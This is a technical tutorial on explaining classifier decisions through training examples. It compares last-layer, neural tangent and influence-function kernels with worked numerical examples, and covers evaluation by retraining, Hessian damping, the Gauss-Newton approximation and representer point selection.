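# Choosing a kernel to explain classifier decisions by training examples: last-layer, neural tangent and influence-function kernels

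## Explaining a classifier's decision through its training examples

Training data attribution traces a trained model's output back to the examples the model learned from. For a single decision, an attribution method gives every training example a score for how much it matters to that decision. People use these scores to find mislabeled data, debug errors, and ask why a model put an input in a particular class. Many of the methods rely on a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two inputs are. A trained network provides several kernels that rank the training examples differently, so the explanation depends partly on which kernel is chosen.

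### A small classifier

A classifier assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. For example, in *Sample Based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023) trained a small network to tell handwritten 1s from handwritten 5s, using around 6,000 training images of each digit. The network has three layers and about 95,000 *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. Over 50 training runs, it averaged 97.93% accuracy on 2,000 test images.

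For each image x, the network computes a single number, the *logit*, written f(x). A positive logit means "5" and a negative one means "1". The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts the logit into the probability of "5", so a logit of 0 means even odds and a logit of 4 means a 98% probability of "5". The *loss* measures how badly the output fits the true label. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to that label, so it is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one.

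Training starts from random parameters and lowers the average loss in small steps. Each step takes a batch of images and computes the *gradient* of their loss, a list of 95,000 derivatives that give how fast the loss changes with each parameter. The step then changes the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this loss, and the *learning rate* sets the size of the change. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the parameters saved at some point in training. Tsai and colleagues used seven checkpoints, evenly spaced from the random start to the finished network, for one of the methods they compared.

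Some methods also need the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Even for this small network, the full matrix would have about nine billion entries, so methods that use it rely on approximations.

### One signed score per training image

Suppose the network correctly classifies a sloppy 5, with a logit of 1. The task is to give each of the roughly 12,000 training images a signed score for that decision. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) likewise defines a data attribution method as a function that takes an example of interest and a training set, and returns a real number for each training example's importance to a chosen output of the model.

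If the output is the logit for "5", a positive score marks a training image that pushed the logit up, and a negative score marks one that pushed it down. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists several names for these two groups, including proponents and opponents, helpful and harmful, and excitatory and inhibitory. Signs need care because an image that raises the logit of the right class lowers the loss. In *LoRIF* (2026), which presents an attribution method for large models, a positive score means that the loss on the test input is expected to rise if the training example is removed, so positive still means helpful.

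The logit, the probability and the loss are different things to explain, even though each determines the others once the label is known. Suppose a group of training images adds 4 to a logit. If the logit would otherwise have been 0, the probability rises from 50% to 98%. If it would otherwise have been 4, the probability rises from 98.2% to 99.97% and the loss falls from 0.018 to 0.0003. The group contributes equally to the logit in both cases, but adds almost nothing to the probability in the second. Researchers therefore often explain the logit or, with more than two classes, the log-odds of the correct class, log(p/(1 − p)). With two classes, these log-odds equal the logit for one label and its negative for the other.

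Saturation also affects the training side. For a training image of a 5, the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p − 1, which approaches zero as the network fits that image better. Many attribution scores include this derivative as a factor. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes models whose logits were so large that many of these factors came out as zero, which made the scores zero too. Dropping the factor did not reduce the scores' predictive accuracy and often improved it.

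### Feature maps, kernels and weights

The simplest explanation by example is to show the training image most similar to the test image. In their survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023) stress that similarity depends on the space in which distance is measured. Distance between pixels depends only on the data, while distance between the network's internal activations also depends on the model. They also distinguish similar examples from influential ones, which are the examples that shifted the model's decision boundary during training. An image can easily be similar without being influential, or influential without being similar.

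A *feature map* is a rule Φ that turns an input into a vector. The matching kernel is the inner product K(x, z) = ⟨Φ(x), Φ(z)⟩, which multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. A theorem quoted in *Positive Definite Kernels in Machine Learning* (2009) states that positive definite kernels are exactly the functions that some feature map produces in this way, so choosing a kernel means choosing what to count as a feature.

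A simple example uses two features, the amount of ink along the top of the image and the roundness of its lower half. Both are measured relative to an average image, so they can be negative. The sloppy 5 has features (1, 1). Three training images compare with it as follows.

| Training image | Features | Kernel with the test image | Example weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a clear 5 | (1, 2) | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
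| B, a plain 1 | (−2, −1) | −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| C, a 1 with a long flag | (2, 0) | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Sum | | | | 1 |

By this kernel, A is the most similar image. If we change the kernel by doubling the first feature before comparing the same images, the kernel values become 6, −9 and 8, and C is the most similar instead.

The remaining columns show the form that most of the methods discussed below share:

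score of training example i for test input x = αᵢ · K(xᵢ, x)

Each training example has an *example weight* αᵢ that is the same for every test input, which Tsai and colleagues call "global importance". Only the kernel depends on the test input. Image B supports "5" even though it is a 1. Its weight is negative because it is a 1, and its kernel value is negative because it is the opposite of the test image in both features, so their product is positive. Image C is also a 1, but it resembles the test image, so it counts against "5".

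Why multiply a weight by a kernel, of all things? One reason comes from *kernel machines*, models that predict f(x) = ⟨θ, Φ(x)⟩ with a fixed feature map and a trainable vector θ. The gradient of the loss on image i with respect to θ is a number (the derivative of the loss with respect to the logit) times the vector Φ(xᵢ). Every training step therefore adds multiples of training feature vectors to θ. If θ starts at zero, it ends as a weighted sum, θ = Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), and putting this into the prediction gives

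f(x) = ⟨Σ αᵢΦ(xᵢ), Φ(x)⟩ = Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x).

The prediction is therefore the sum of the scores. In the table, θ is (−0.5, 1.5) and its inner product with (1, 1) is 1, which is also the sum of the scores. The weights are specific to the kernel they were fitted with. Under the stretched kernel, the same three weights would give −0.5, so one would have to refit them.

The other reason is axiomatic. Tsai and colleagues prove that a scoring rule has the weight-times-kernel form exactly when it meets five conditions:

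- The score changes continuously with the test input.
- A training example with no effect on itself has no effect on anything else.
- If one training example has no effect on another, the reverse holds too, provided that both have some effect on themselves.
- Multiplying the scores around any closed loop of training examples gives the same product in both directions.
- The matrix of scores among any set of training examples never has a negative determinant.

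A further condition, *efficiency*, requires the scores to sum to the prediction. A kernel machine can meet it exactly, but a general neural network can meet it only approximately. The second and third conditions have some intuitive appeal. According to the paper, the first and last are included mainly for mathematical reasons. The theorem allows K to be any continuous positive definite kernel, including one that doesn't depend on the network at all, so the choice between kernels has to be based on experiments.

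### Testing scores by retraining

Plausible-looking top-ranked images are weak evidence that those images influenced the classifier's decision. Park and colleagues call such inspection subjective and unreliable, since two images can look alike without one having much influence on how the model treats the other. Stronger tests change the training set, retrain the model, and measure how its output changes.

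*Leave-one-out retraining* removes a single example and trains the model again. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, define an example's influence as the output of the model trained on all the data minus the output of the model trained without that example. This is the most direct meaning of "importance", but it is hard to measure. Training involves random starting parameters and a random order of batches, so two runs on identical data give different networks, and removing one image in 12,000 usually changes the output less than that. Measuring the effect therefore requires averaging over many runs. *LoRIF* includes a check of this kind on a small language model. For each of 50 random seeds, one model was trained on all the data and 50 more were each trained without one chosen example, so covering 50 examples took 2,550 training runs. The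 average can also miss an example's effect on how much predictions vary. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary far more from run to run.

A *deletion score* measures the effect of removing many training examples at once, chosen by the method under test. Tsai and colleagues delete the training images with the most negative scores for a test image, retrain, and record how far the prediction rises. They repeat this for deletions of up to 10% of the training set, in steps of 2%, and average the changes. A larger rise means the method found images that were lowering the prediction. A related test, which *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) calls the brittleness test, counts how many top-ranked examples one must remove before the predicted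 label flips.

Deleting the top-ranked training examples and retraining produces a large effect that is easy to detect, and it tests the part of the ranking that a person would read. It doesn't show whether the remaining examples are in the right order, or which of the deleted examples caused the effect. It also takes a lot of compute per decision, because each test image has its own list of deletions and needs its own retrained networks.

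The *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, instead uses models trained on random subsets of the training set, all the same size (often half the data). For a given test image, each model's predicted output is the sum of the scores of the training examples in its subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over test images. It is 1 when the two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

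This example uses four training images, with scores a = 3, b = 1, c = −1 and d = −2, and three subsets of two images each. The logits of the retrained models are invented.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Logit after retraining | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 4 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| a, d | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 3 |
| b, c | 0 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 |

The differences in rank are 0, −1 and 1, and their squares sum to 2. Spearman's formula for m subsets is 1 − 6 · (sum of squares)/(m(m² − 1)), which here gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

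Three subsets are far too few in practice. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) used 300 subsets with 40 training runs each, or 12,000 networks, to build a reference set for one image benchmark, partly because leftover training noise lowers the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The same networks can be reused for every test image and every attribution method, unlike networks retrained for a deletion test.

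The LDS depends only on ranks, so multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, and a high value does not mean that the predicted changes are the right size. It also sums scores over thousands of examples, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that one badly wrong score can spoil these sums even where it would barely affect a deletion test. A method may also do well on random halves of the data and still get the few top-ranked images wrong.

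### Adding up a prediction and forecasting a removal

The score of −2 for image C is its contribution to the logit of one trained model. Retraining without C would not necessarily raise the logit by 2, because the new model would have different weights on A and B.

Scores that sum exactly to a logit can still fail to predict how the logit would change if a training example were removed. Suppose the training set contains two identical copies of image A, each with a score of 0.75. If we delete one copy and retrain, the loss on the other is harder to reduce, so training gives it more weight. The logit therefore falls by less than 0.75, perhaps by very little.

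Most attribution methods nevertheless treat the effect of removing a group as the sum of its members' effects. The guide to *Bergson* (2026), an open-source attribution library, states that this assumption makes the problem tractable. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example where it fails. Four groups of training data form two pairs, and the model succeeds only if its training set includes at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, each group should get the same score, 1/4, so the predicted value for every subset of two groups is 1/2. But four of the six such subsets succeed and two fail. The LDS is undefined here because the predictions are all equal and can't be ranked.

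Summing scores can also lose a lot of predictive accuracy in real retraining. On a reasoning task with eight groups of training data, Heidari and colleagues fitted a nonlinear model to retraining outcomes, and its direct predictions for new subsets reached a rank correlation of 0.738. When they reduced the model to one score per group and summed the scores, the correlation fell to 0.386. A poor LDS can therefore come from a bad kernel or from summing the scores, and changing the kernel fixes only the first problem.

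The weight-times-kernel form leaves open which kernel to use and at which parameter values to compute it. The candidates are the *last-layer kernel*, which compares the activations that feed the network's final layer; the *neural tangent kernel*, which compares gradients of the output with respect to all the parameters; and the *influence kernel*, which puts the inverse Hessian between those gradients. The parameter values matter because a network's features change as it trains, so the similarity between two images in the finished network may differ from their similarity when the network was learning from one of them. Checkpoints saved during training can recover some of that history.

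## Three kernels and the different examples they select

A single formula covers the last-layer, neural tangent and influence kernels. Let g(x) be the gradient of the logit f(x) with respect to the parameters, computed at their final values. All three kernels then have the form

K(x, z) = g(x)ᵀ M g(z),

where M is a square matrix with one row and one column per parameter. When M is diagonal, its entries set how much each parameter counts in the inner product. The kernels differ only in M.

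| Kernel | M |
|---|---|
| Neural tangent kernel (NTK) | The identity matrix |
| Last-layer kernel | A mask, with 1s on the diagonal for the final layer's parameters and 0s everywhere else |
| Influence kernel | The inverse of the Hessian |

### The neural tangent kernel

With the identity for M, the kernel is the plain inner product of two gradients. It measures how much a training step on one image moves the network's output on another. A step on image z alone changes the parameters by −ηℓ′(z)g(z), where η is the learning rate and ℓ′(z) is the derivative of the loss on z with respect to its logit. Any small change Δ in the parameters changes the logit of x by about g(x)·Δ, so

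change in f(x) ≈ η · (−ℓ′(z)) · g(x)ᵀg(z).

Apart from the learning rate, this is a weight times a kernel. The weight −ℓ′(z) is 1 − p for a 5 and −p for a 1, where p is the probability of "5". The kernel scales the image's effect on the model's output at x.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel to describe how a network's outputs change during training. When the training steps are very small, the logit of x changes at a rate proportional to the sum of −ℓ′(xᵢ)K(xᵢ, x) over the training images. If K stayed fixed, the network would learn exactly as a kernel machine does. In an ordinary network, K is random at the start and changes during training because the gradients depend on the parameters.

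Jacot and colleagues proved that both the randomness and the variation disappear as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. For fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity, the NTK converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting parameters. It then stays constant during training, under a condition that holds for least-squares regression, among other cases. When the kernel is constant, the changes at each step add up to a total change of Σ αᵢK(xᵢ, x) in the logit of x. The *tracked weight* αᵢ is the learning rate times the sum of the example's −ℓ′ values over training.

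The digit classifier is far from infinitely wide, so using its final NTK means assuming that this kernel is a good approximation of the ones from earlier in training.

### The last-layer kernel as one part of the NTK

The final layer computes f(x) = φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is the vector of activations that reach it and w is its weight vector. (A bias term would add a constant 1 to the activations.) The derivative of f(x) with respect to w is simply φ(x). The full gradient therefore splits into two blocks, g(x) = (u(x), φ(x)), where u(x) holds the derivatives for all the earlier layers. The mask sets u to zero, which leaves

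K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z)

for the last-layer kernel, while the full NTK is

K(x, z) = φ(x)·φ(z) + u(x)·u(z).

The earlier layers' share is itself a sum over layers. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, write the gradient for a fully connected layer as a product of two vectors. One is a, the activations entering the layer, and the other is s, the derivatives of the network's output with respect to what the layer computes. The inner product of two such gradients factors into

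(a(x)·a(z)) × (s(x)·s(z)).

Two images are similar in a layer if they produce similar activations there and the logit responds to the layer similarly for both. In the final layer of a two-class network, this response, s, equals 1 for every image, so similarity depends only on the activations.

The last-layer kernel does not include the final layer's weights w. Suppose w = (1, 0), so that the second activation has no effect on the logit. If a test image has activations (1, 5), a training image with the same activations gets a kernel value of 26, while one with activations (2, 0) gets only 2. The second activation contributes 25 of the 26, even though the final layer multiplies it by zero. If the scores sum to the logit, such contributions must cancel out across the training set, but they can still determine which images rank highest.

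Another possible problem is that many networks use ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, so φ(x)·φ(z) is never negative. With the weights above, no training 5 can count against "5" for any test image, and no training 1 can count in favor of it. The earlier layers can change this because the derivatives in s can have either sign.

The last-layer kernel has an exact interpretation, which the NTK lacks. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) hold the features fixed and take one gradient step that raises the output on a training example z, ignoring its label. The step adds ηφ(z) to w. Because the output is linear in w, this raises the output on x by exactly ηφ(x)·φ(z).

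In language models of up to 52 billion parameters, Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread about evenly across layers on average. The upper and lower layers responded to patterns closer to the wording, and the middle layers to more abstract ones. This suggests that a last-layer kernel leaves out most of the total influence, including the more abstract kind of similarity found in the middle layers. The evidence is indirect for a digit classifier, though. They also measured influence rather than the NTK, and only in one type of layer.

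### Deriving the influence kernel

Influence functions estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They come from robust statistics, where researchers in the 1970s used them to study how much a fitted model depends on single data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them into deep learning.

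Let R(θ) be the average training loss over n examples, and let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z. Give z a small extra weight ε, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ). At a minimum the gradient is zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the derivative of the left side with respect to ε is zero as well. At ε = 0, that derivative gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ),

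where H is the Hessian of R. Mathematicians call this step *implicit differentiation*, because it finds how the minimum moves without ever solving for the minimum.

Two uses of the chain rule finish the derivation. The logit of x changes at the rate g(x)ᵀ dθ/dε. The loss on z depends on the parameters only through the logit of z, so ∇L(z, θ) = ℓ′(z)g(z). Putting these together,

df(x)/dε = −ℓ′(z) · g(x)ᵀH⁻¹g(z).

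The factor −ℓ′(z) is the same weight as in a single training step, and the rest is the influence kernel. Tsai and colleagues use this factorization to include influence functions in their weight-times-kernel family.

Koh and Liang applied the formula to the loss on the test example rather than to its logit. With two classes, this multiplies every score for that test example by the same number. If that number is negative, the signs and the order of the scores reverse; otherwise the order stays the same.

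Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average loss, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. Under the formula, z's estimated contribution to the logit is 1/n times its score.

A model with one parameter θ, which it predicts for every input, shows how this estimate can be wrong. With loss ½(θ − y)² and training targets 1, 2, 3 and 6, the best θ is the mean of the targets, 3. Both the gradient and the Hessian are 1, and the weight of the last example is 6 − 3 = 3, so its estimated contribution is 3/4. Removing it and refitting gives a mean of 2, so its true contribution was 1. The estimate is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n, which is 3/4 here but would be almost 1 with 12,000 examples. The formula also assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which causes other errors in neural networks.

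Koh and Liang used a linear classifier for 1s and 7s to show what the inverse Hessian adds. This model has no hidden layers, so g(x) is the image itself and the NTK and last-layer kernel are identical. Because pixel values are never negative, every training 7 appeared to help the model recognize a test 7 when the inverse Hessian was left out, and every training 1 appeared to hurt. Including the inverse Hessian showed that many training 7s were harmful. For a linear classifier on all ten digits, the formula's predictions closely matched the changes in loss measured by leave-one-out retraining.

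A positive similarity can become negative because H⁻¹ is usually not diagonal. Suppose two features often occur together, so that H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse has rows (2/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). An image with only the first feature and an image with only the second have an inner product of 0, but their influence kernel value is −1/3. If a training example raises the weight on the second feature, the predictions for images with both features become too high. Refitting corrects this by lowering the weight on the first feature.

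Koh and Liang also saw effects like this with photographs. They trained only the top layer of a network to distinguish dogs from fish, using 900 training images of each. Some of the training images that most helped it recognize a fish showed dogs.

### Three images and three rankings

A model with three parameters shows how the kernels differ. The first two parameters belong to earlier layers and the third belongs to the last layer. The training loss curves steeply along the first parameter (second derivative 4), gently along the second (0.25), and moderately along the third (1). The Hessian is diag(4, 0.25, 1), and its inverse is diag(0.25, 4, 1).

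The test image has gradient (1, 1, 1), so its logit responds equally to all three parameters. Training images A, B and C below are new, and each has an example weight of 1.

| Training image | Gradient | NTK score | Influence score | Last-layer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | **3** | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | **4** | 0 |
| C | (0, 0, 2) | 2 | 2 | **2** |

A has the largest gradient, so it ranks first by the NTK. A single training step on A would move the test logit more than the same kind of step on B or C.

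B ranks first by the influence kernel because the average training loss has low curvature along B's parameter. Moving a distance δ from the minimum along a direction with curvature h raises the average loss by ½hδ², and the slope there is hδ. An example whose loss gradient has size s therefore moves the minimum by s/h. A's gradient is three times as large as B's, but A moves its parameter by only 3/4, while B moves its own by 1/0.25 = 4.

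Koh and Liang similarly describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' "resistance" to the removal of an example. Steep directions are usually those that affect the predictions for many training images. If A were removed, these other images would keep its parameter at roughly the same value. Few images depend on B's parameter, so B strongly affects its value. The influence kernel therefore tends to favor training images that resemble the test image in some unusual respect. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which applies influence functions to the control of language models, likewise describes the curvature correction as favoring specific effects over directions that perturb the model broadly.

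A and B affect only the earlier layers, so the last-layer kernel's mask sets their scores to zero and C ranks first.

The influence kernel is also an ordinary inner product of feature vectors, once we divide each entry of the gradient by the square root of the curvature. The test image becomes (0.5, 2, 1), A becomes (1.5, 0, 0), B becomes (0, 2, 0) and C stays at (0, 0, 2). The inner products of A, B and C with the test image are 0.75, 4 and 2, as in the table.

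The division also makes the influence kernel independent of the parameters' units. Suppose we replace B's parameter with 2v, where v is a new parameter. The network computes the same outputs, but its derivatives with respect to v are twice as large as those with respect to the old parameter. B's NTK score rises from 1 to 4, which puts B first. Its influence score stays at 4 because the curvature along v is also four times as large.

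The NTK's dependence on units is partly justified, since gradient descent would also take different steps in the rewritten network. But it means that an explanation based on the NTK depends on how someone chose to write the network down. For instance, Jacot and colleagues divide each layer's weighted sums by the square root of the layer's width, which changes the derivatives but not which functions the network can represent.

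The three rankings can disagree without any of them being miscalculated. In the framework of Li and colleagues, M describes how the parameters respond to a training example. M is proportional to the identity for one gradient step and equals the inverse Hessian when training continues to a new minimum. In their experiments with a linear classifier, these two responses gave nearly uncorrelated rankings.

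A hybrid of the last-layer and influence kernels sets M to the inverse of the Hessian's last-layer block, with zeros elsewhere. In this example it gives C a score of 2 and the others 0. Tsai and colleagues used the hybrid for their text classifiers, which have about 1.6 million parameters, because inverting the full Hessian would have taken too much computation. Their influence scores for text are therefore not a test of the full influence kernel.

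### More than two classes

A classifier with c classes computes c logits, so its gradient becomes a matrix J(x) with one row per class. The kernel becomes a c × c matrix too:

K(x, z) = J(x) M J(z)ᵀ.

The entry in row j and column k of the kernel matrix describes how changing training example z's logit for class k affects the test example's logit for class j. The example weight becomes a vector with one entry per class. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the entry is 1 − p for the correct class and −p for every other class, where p is the network's probability for that class. The training example's score for class j is row j of the matrix times this vector.

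Tsai and colleagues give this version of all three kernels in the appendix to their paper. For the last-layer kernel, the matrix is just φ(x)·φ(z) times the identity, because each class has its own final weight vector, and updating that vector to change the class's logit doesn't affect the other logits.

Suppose a network that distinguishes 1s, 5s and 7s gives a training image of a 5 the probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights are −0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. If φ(x)·φ(z) is 10, the image's scores for the three classes are −1, 3 and −2.

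In the full NTK, the classes interact because they use the same earlier layers. If the diagonal entries stay at 10 but the entries linking "1" and "7" are 4, perhaps because both logits rely on detectors for straight strokes, the score for "1" is 10 × (−0.1) + 4 × (−0.2) = −1.8, and the score for "7" is −2.4. The image lowers the logit for "1" almost twice as much as before, partly because training pushed down its logit for "7".

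With c classes, the full matrix has c² entries for every pair of examples, or a million for 1,000 classes, so researchers often avoid computing it. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (Shin, Rho and Kang, 2026) uses the NTK to value training data. Following earlier work, it computes the kernel for the first logit only and uses that number for every class. This shortcut has some theoretical support, because Jacot and colleagues proved that in the infinite-width limit the matrix is a single number times the identity, so every logit has the same kernel. In a finite network, the shortcut drops interactions between classes, like the one between "1" and "7".

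Another way to avoid the matrix is to attribute only the log-odds of the correct class. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024) note in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* that TRAK does this, which lets it use the two-class formulas for many classes. The kernel then depends on the labels as well as the images, because the gradient for each training example is the gradient of its own label's log-odds.

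### When the inverse Hessian is not a valid kernel

A valid kernel has to be *positive semi-definite*. This means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₘ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₘ,

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Many papers on kernels call this property "positive definite". The condition is necessary because the double sum is the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢΦ(xᵢ), which can't be negative. For kernels of the form g(x)ᵀMg(z), the sum is vᵀMv, where v = Σ cᵢg(xᵢ). This is the squared length of v when M is the identity (the NTK), and the squared length of v's last-layer part when M is the mask (the last-layer kernel). Both kernels are therefore valid at any parameter values, even those of an untrained network.

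The influence kernel is guaranteed to be valid only if the Hessian has positive curvature in every direction. Negative curvature can make the kernel invalid, and zero curvature in any direction means the Hessian has no inverse. Koh and Liang's derivation assumes positive curvature, but neural networks usually violate this assumption. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that the loss is not convex and that practitioners often stop training early. The resulting parameters are not at a minimum, so the Hessian often has zero or negative eigenvalues.

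If the curvature along B's parameter were −0.25 instead of 0.25, the matching entry of H⁻¹ would be −4, and so would B's kernel value with itself. No feature map can produce this value, because a feature vector's squared length cannot be negative. B's score for the test image would also change from 4 to −4, moving B from first place to last. That score would no longer describe any retrained model, because the loss would have a maximum along this parameter instead of a minimum, and the formula would calculate how far that maximum shifts.

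One remedy is *damping*, which adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian before inverting it. Koh and Liang did this for a small image network that had not converged after 500,000 steps. With λ = 0.01, their predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured by removing training images and training further.

Damping the Hessian produces a valid kernel only if λ is larger than the size of the most negative eigenvalue, as Wei and colleagues state. In the example above, λ = 0.01 is too small because the curvature is still negative, at −0.24. Raising λ to 0.26 makes the curvature positive, at 0.01, but B's score rises to 100. Choosing λ safely would require knowing the most negative eigenvalue of a huge matrix.

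The *Gauss-Newton approximation* removes the negative curvature at its source. The second derivative of the loss on one example has two parts:

∇²L(z) = ℓ″(z) g(z)g(z)ᵀ + ℓ′(z) ∇²f(z).

The part with ℓ″ comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the logit. It can't be negative in any direction, because vᵀg(z)g(z)ᵀv is the square of g(z)·v and, for the two-class loss, ℓ″(z) = p(1 − p). The part with ∇²f comes from the curvature of the network's own output, and it can have either sign. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops it, which amounts to treating the logit as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. Averaging over the training set gives

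G = (1/n) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) g(xᵢ)g(xᵢ)ᵀ.

With several classes, the same construction works for any loss convex in the logits. It is exact for the last layer alone, because the logit is linear in w.

The matrix G still needs damping. Each training image adds curvature in only one direction, so 12,000 images can give G at most 12,000 nonzero eigenvalues. The digit classifier has about 95,000 parameters, so at least 83,000 independent directions have no curvature. But any positive λ is now enough, because every eigenvalue of G + λI is at least λ. The inverse therefore exists, and g(x)ᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g(z) is a valid kernel.

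Suppose B's curvature of −0.25 is the sum of 0.05 from the ℓ″ term and −0.30 from the ∇²f term. The approximation keeps only the 0.05, so with λ = 0.01, B's score is 1/(0.05 + 0.01), or about 16.7. The size of λ still affects the ranking, but it can no longer make an image dissimilar to itself.

The common argument for dropping the ∇²f part works for squared error but is less convincing for a classifier. The argument is that the part's factor ℓ′ becomes small once the network fits the data well. With squared error, ℓ″ stays constant, so the dropped part becomes small compared with the kept part. This need not happen with a classifier. For a training image of a 5, ℓ′ is −(1 − p) and ℓ″ is p(1 − p), so both shrink at the same rate as p approaches 1.

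Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) offer a different justification in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They show that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates the solution to a modified training problem that penalizes changes to the network's current predictions and parameters.

The matrix G also connects the influence kernel to the older *Fisher kernel*. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) explains that, for common outputs such as class probabilities, G equals the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities change as the parameters move in each direction. The Fisher kernel places the inverse of this matrix between the log-likelihood gradients of two examples. *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels* (Khanna, Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses this kernel to choose training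 examples that explain a classifier's predictions, and recovers influence functions as a special case. Log-likelihood gradients already include the factor −ℓ′ for both examples, so the training example's weight is part of the Fisher kernel rather than a separate factor.

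## Representer points: explanations from the last layer

Explaining a decision with the last-layer kernel also requires an example weight for each training image. These weights can't be added up from the training steps, as they can in a kernel machine, because a network's last layer starts from random values and the features below it change during training. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) shows how to compute weights from the finished network alone. Its method, *representer point selection*, treats everything below the last layer as a fixed feature map and refits the last layer with a penalty on large parameters.

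### Weights from an L2 penalty

With the features φ(x) fixed, the logit is w·φ(x), and only the last layer's vector w can change. The refit minimizes

(1/n) Σ L(xᵢ) + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squares of w's entries and the positive number λ sets the strength of this *L2 penalty*. At the minimum, the gradient with respect to w is zero:

(1/n) Σ ℓ′(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ) + 2λw = 0.

Solving for w gives

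w = Σ αᵢφ(xᵢ), with αᵢ = −ℓ′(xᵢ)/(2λn),

and taking the inner product with φ(x) gives

f(x) = Σ αᵢ φ(xᵢ)·φ(x).

The logit is therefore exactly the sum of the scores, which the paper calls *representer values*. This requires the penalty, because without it the term containing w would drop out of the second equation and we couldn't solve for w. The weight of a training image of a 5 is (1 − p)/(2λn), so the images that the refitted layer fits worst get the largest weights.

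The refit has to be precise. If it stops early and leaves a nonzero gradient r, the sum differs from w by r/(2λ), which is 500 times r when λ is 0.001. Yeh and colleagues therefore finish with a more exact optimizer than ordinary training uses.

Refitting to the training labels could produce a classifier that behaves differently from the one we want to explain. For a network that someone has already trained, the method instead uses the network's own probabilities as targets. If the original network gives image i a probability qᵢ of being a 5 and the refitted one gives it pᵢ, the weight becomes

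αᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/(2λn).

This formula no longer contains the label. Suppose someone labeled an image of a 5 as a 1, but the original network still gives it a 99% probability of being a 5, and the penalty lowers this to 97%. The image's weight for class 5 is positive, so it counts as support for "5" in similar images. A refit to the labels would have given it a large negative weight.

### The first experiments

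Yeh and colleagues first checked that the refitted network matched the original. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they compared the original probabilities with those computed from the sum of scores. The correlation was almost 1 on both training and test images, and the procedure took less than a minute. However, most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mainly shows that the two networks choose the same classes and is weaker evidence that their logits match.

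The paper's second experiment tested whether the weights αᵢ help find wrong labels. Flipping 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse photographs reduced a logistic regression's test accuracy to 55%. A simulated user then checked the training images in order of the size of their weights, corrected the wrong labels, and retrained the model. This order found about as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the retrained models were more accurate. Both methods beat a random order. But the ranking used only the weights, so the experiment didn't test the last-layer kernel.

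The kernel did matter in a third set of experiments, on animal photographs. For a picture of a rhino, representer points gave similar-looking elephants and zebras as the images that most opposed the label "rhino", while influence functions gave no useful examples. The influence functions also used only the last layer, so the comparison doesn't show whether the earlier layers matter.

The network misclassified 15 of 181 test photographs of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most against "antelope". Each contained an antelope but was labelled as another animal, such as a zebra or an elephant. The researchers concluded that these labels had taught the network to suppress "antelope" when other large animals were present. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing the four images and retraining. Later work also pointed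 to a less interesting possible explanation for why the same four images recurred.

The clearest advantage of representer points was speed. On CIFAR-10, scoring all the training images for one test image took 267 seconds on average with influence functions and 0.1 seconds with representer points, which also required a single 7-second refit beforehand.

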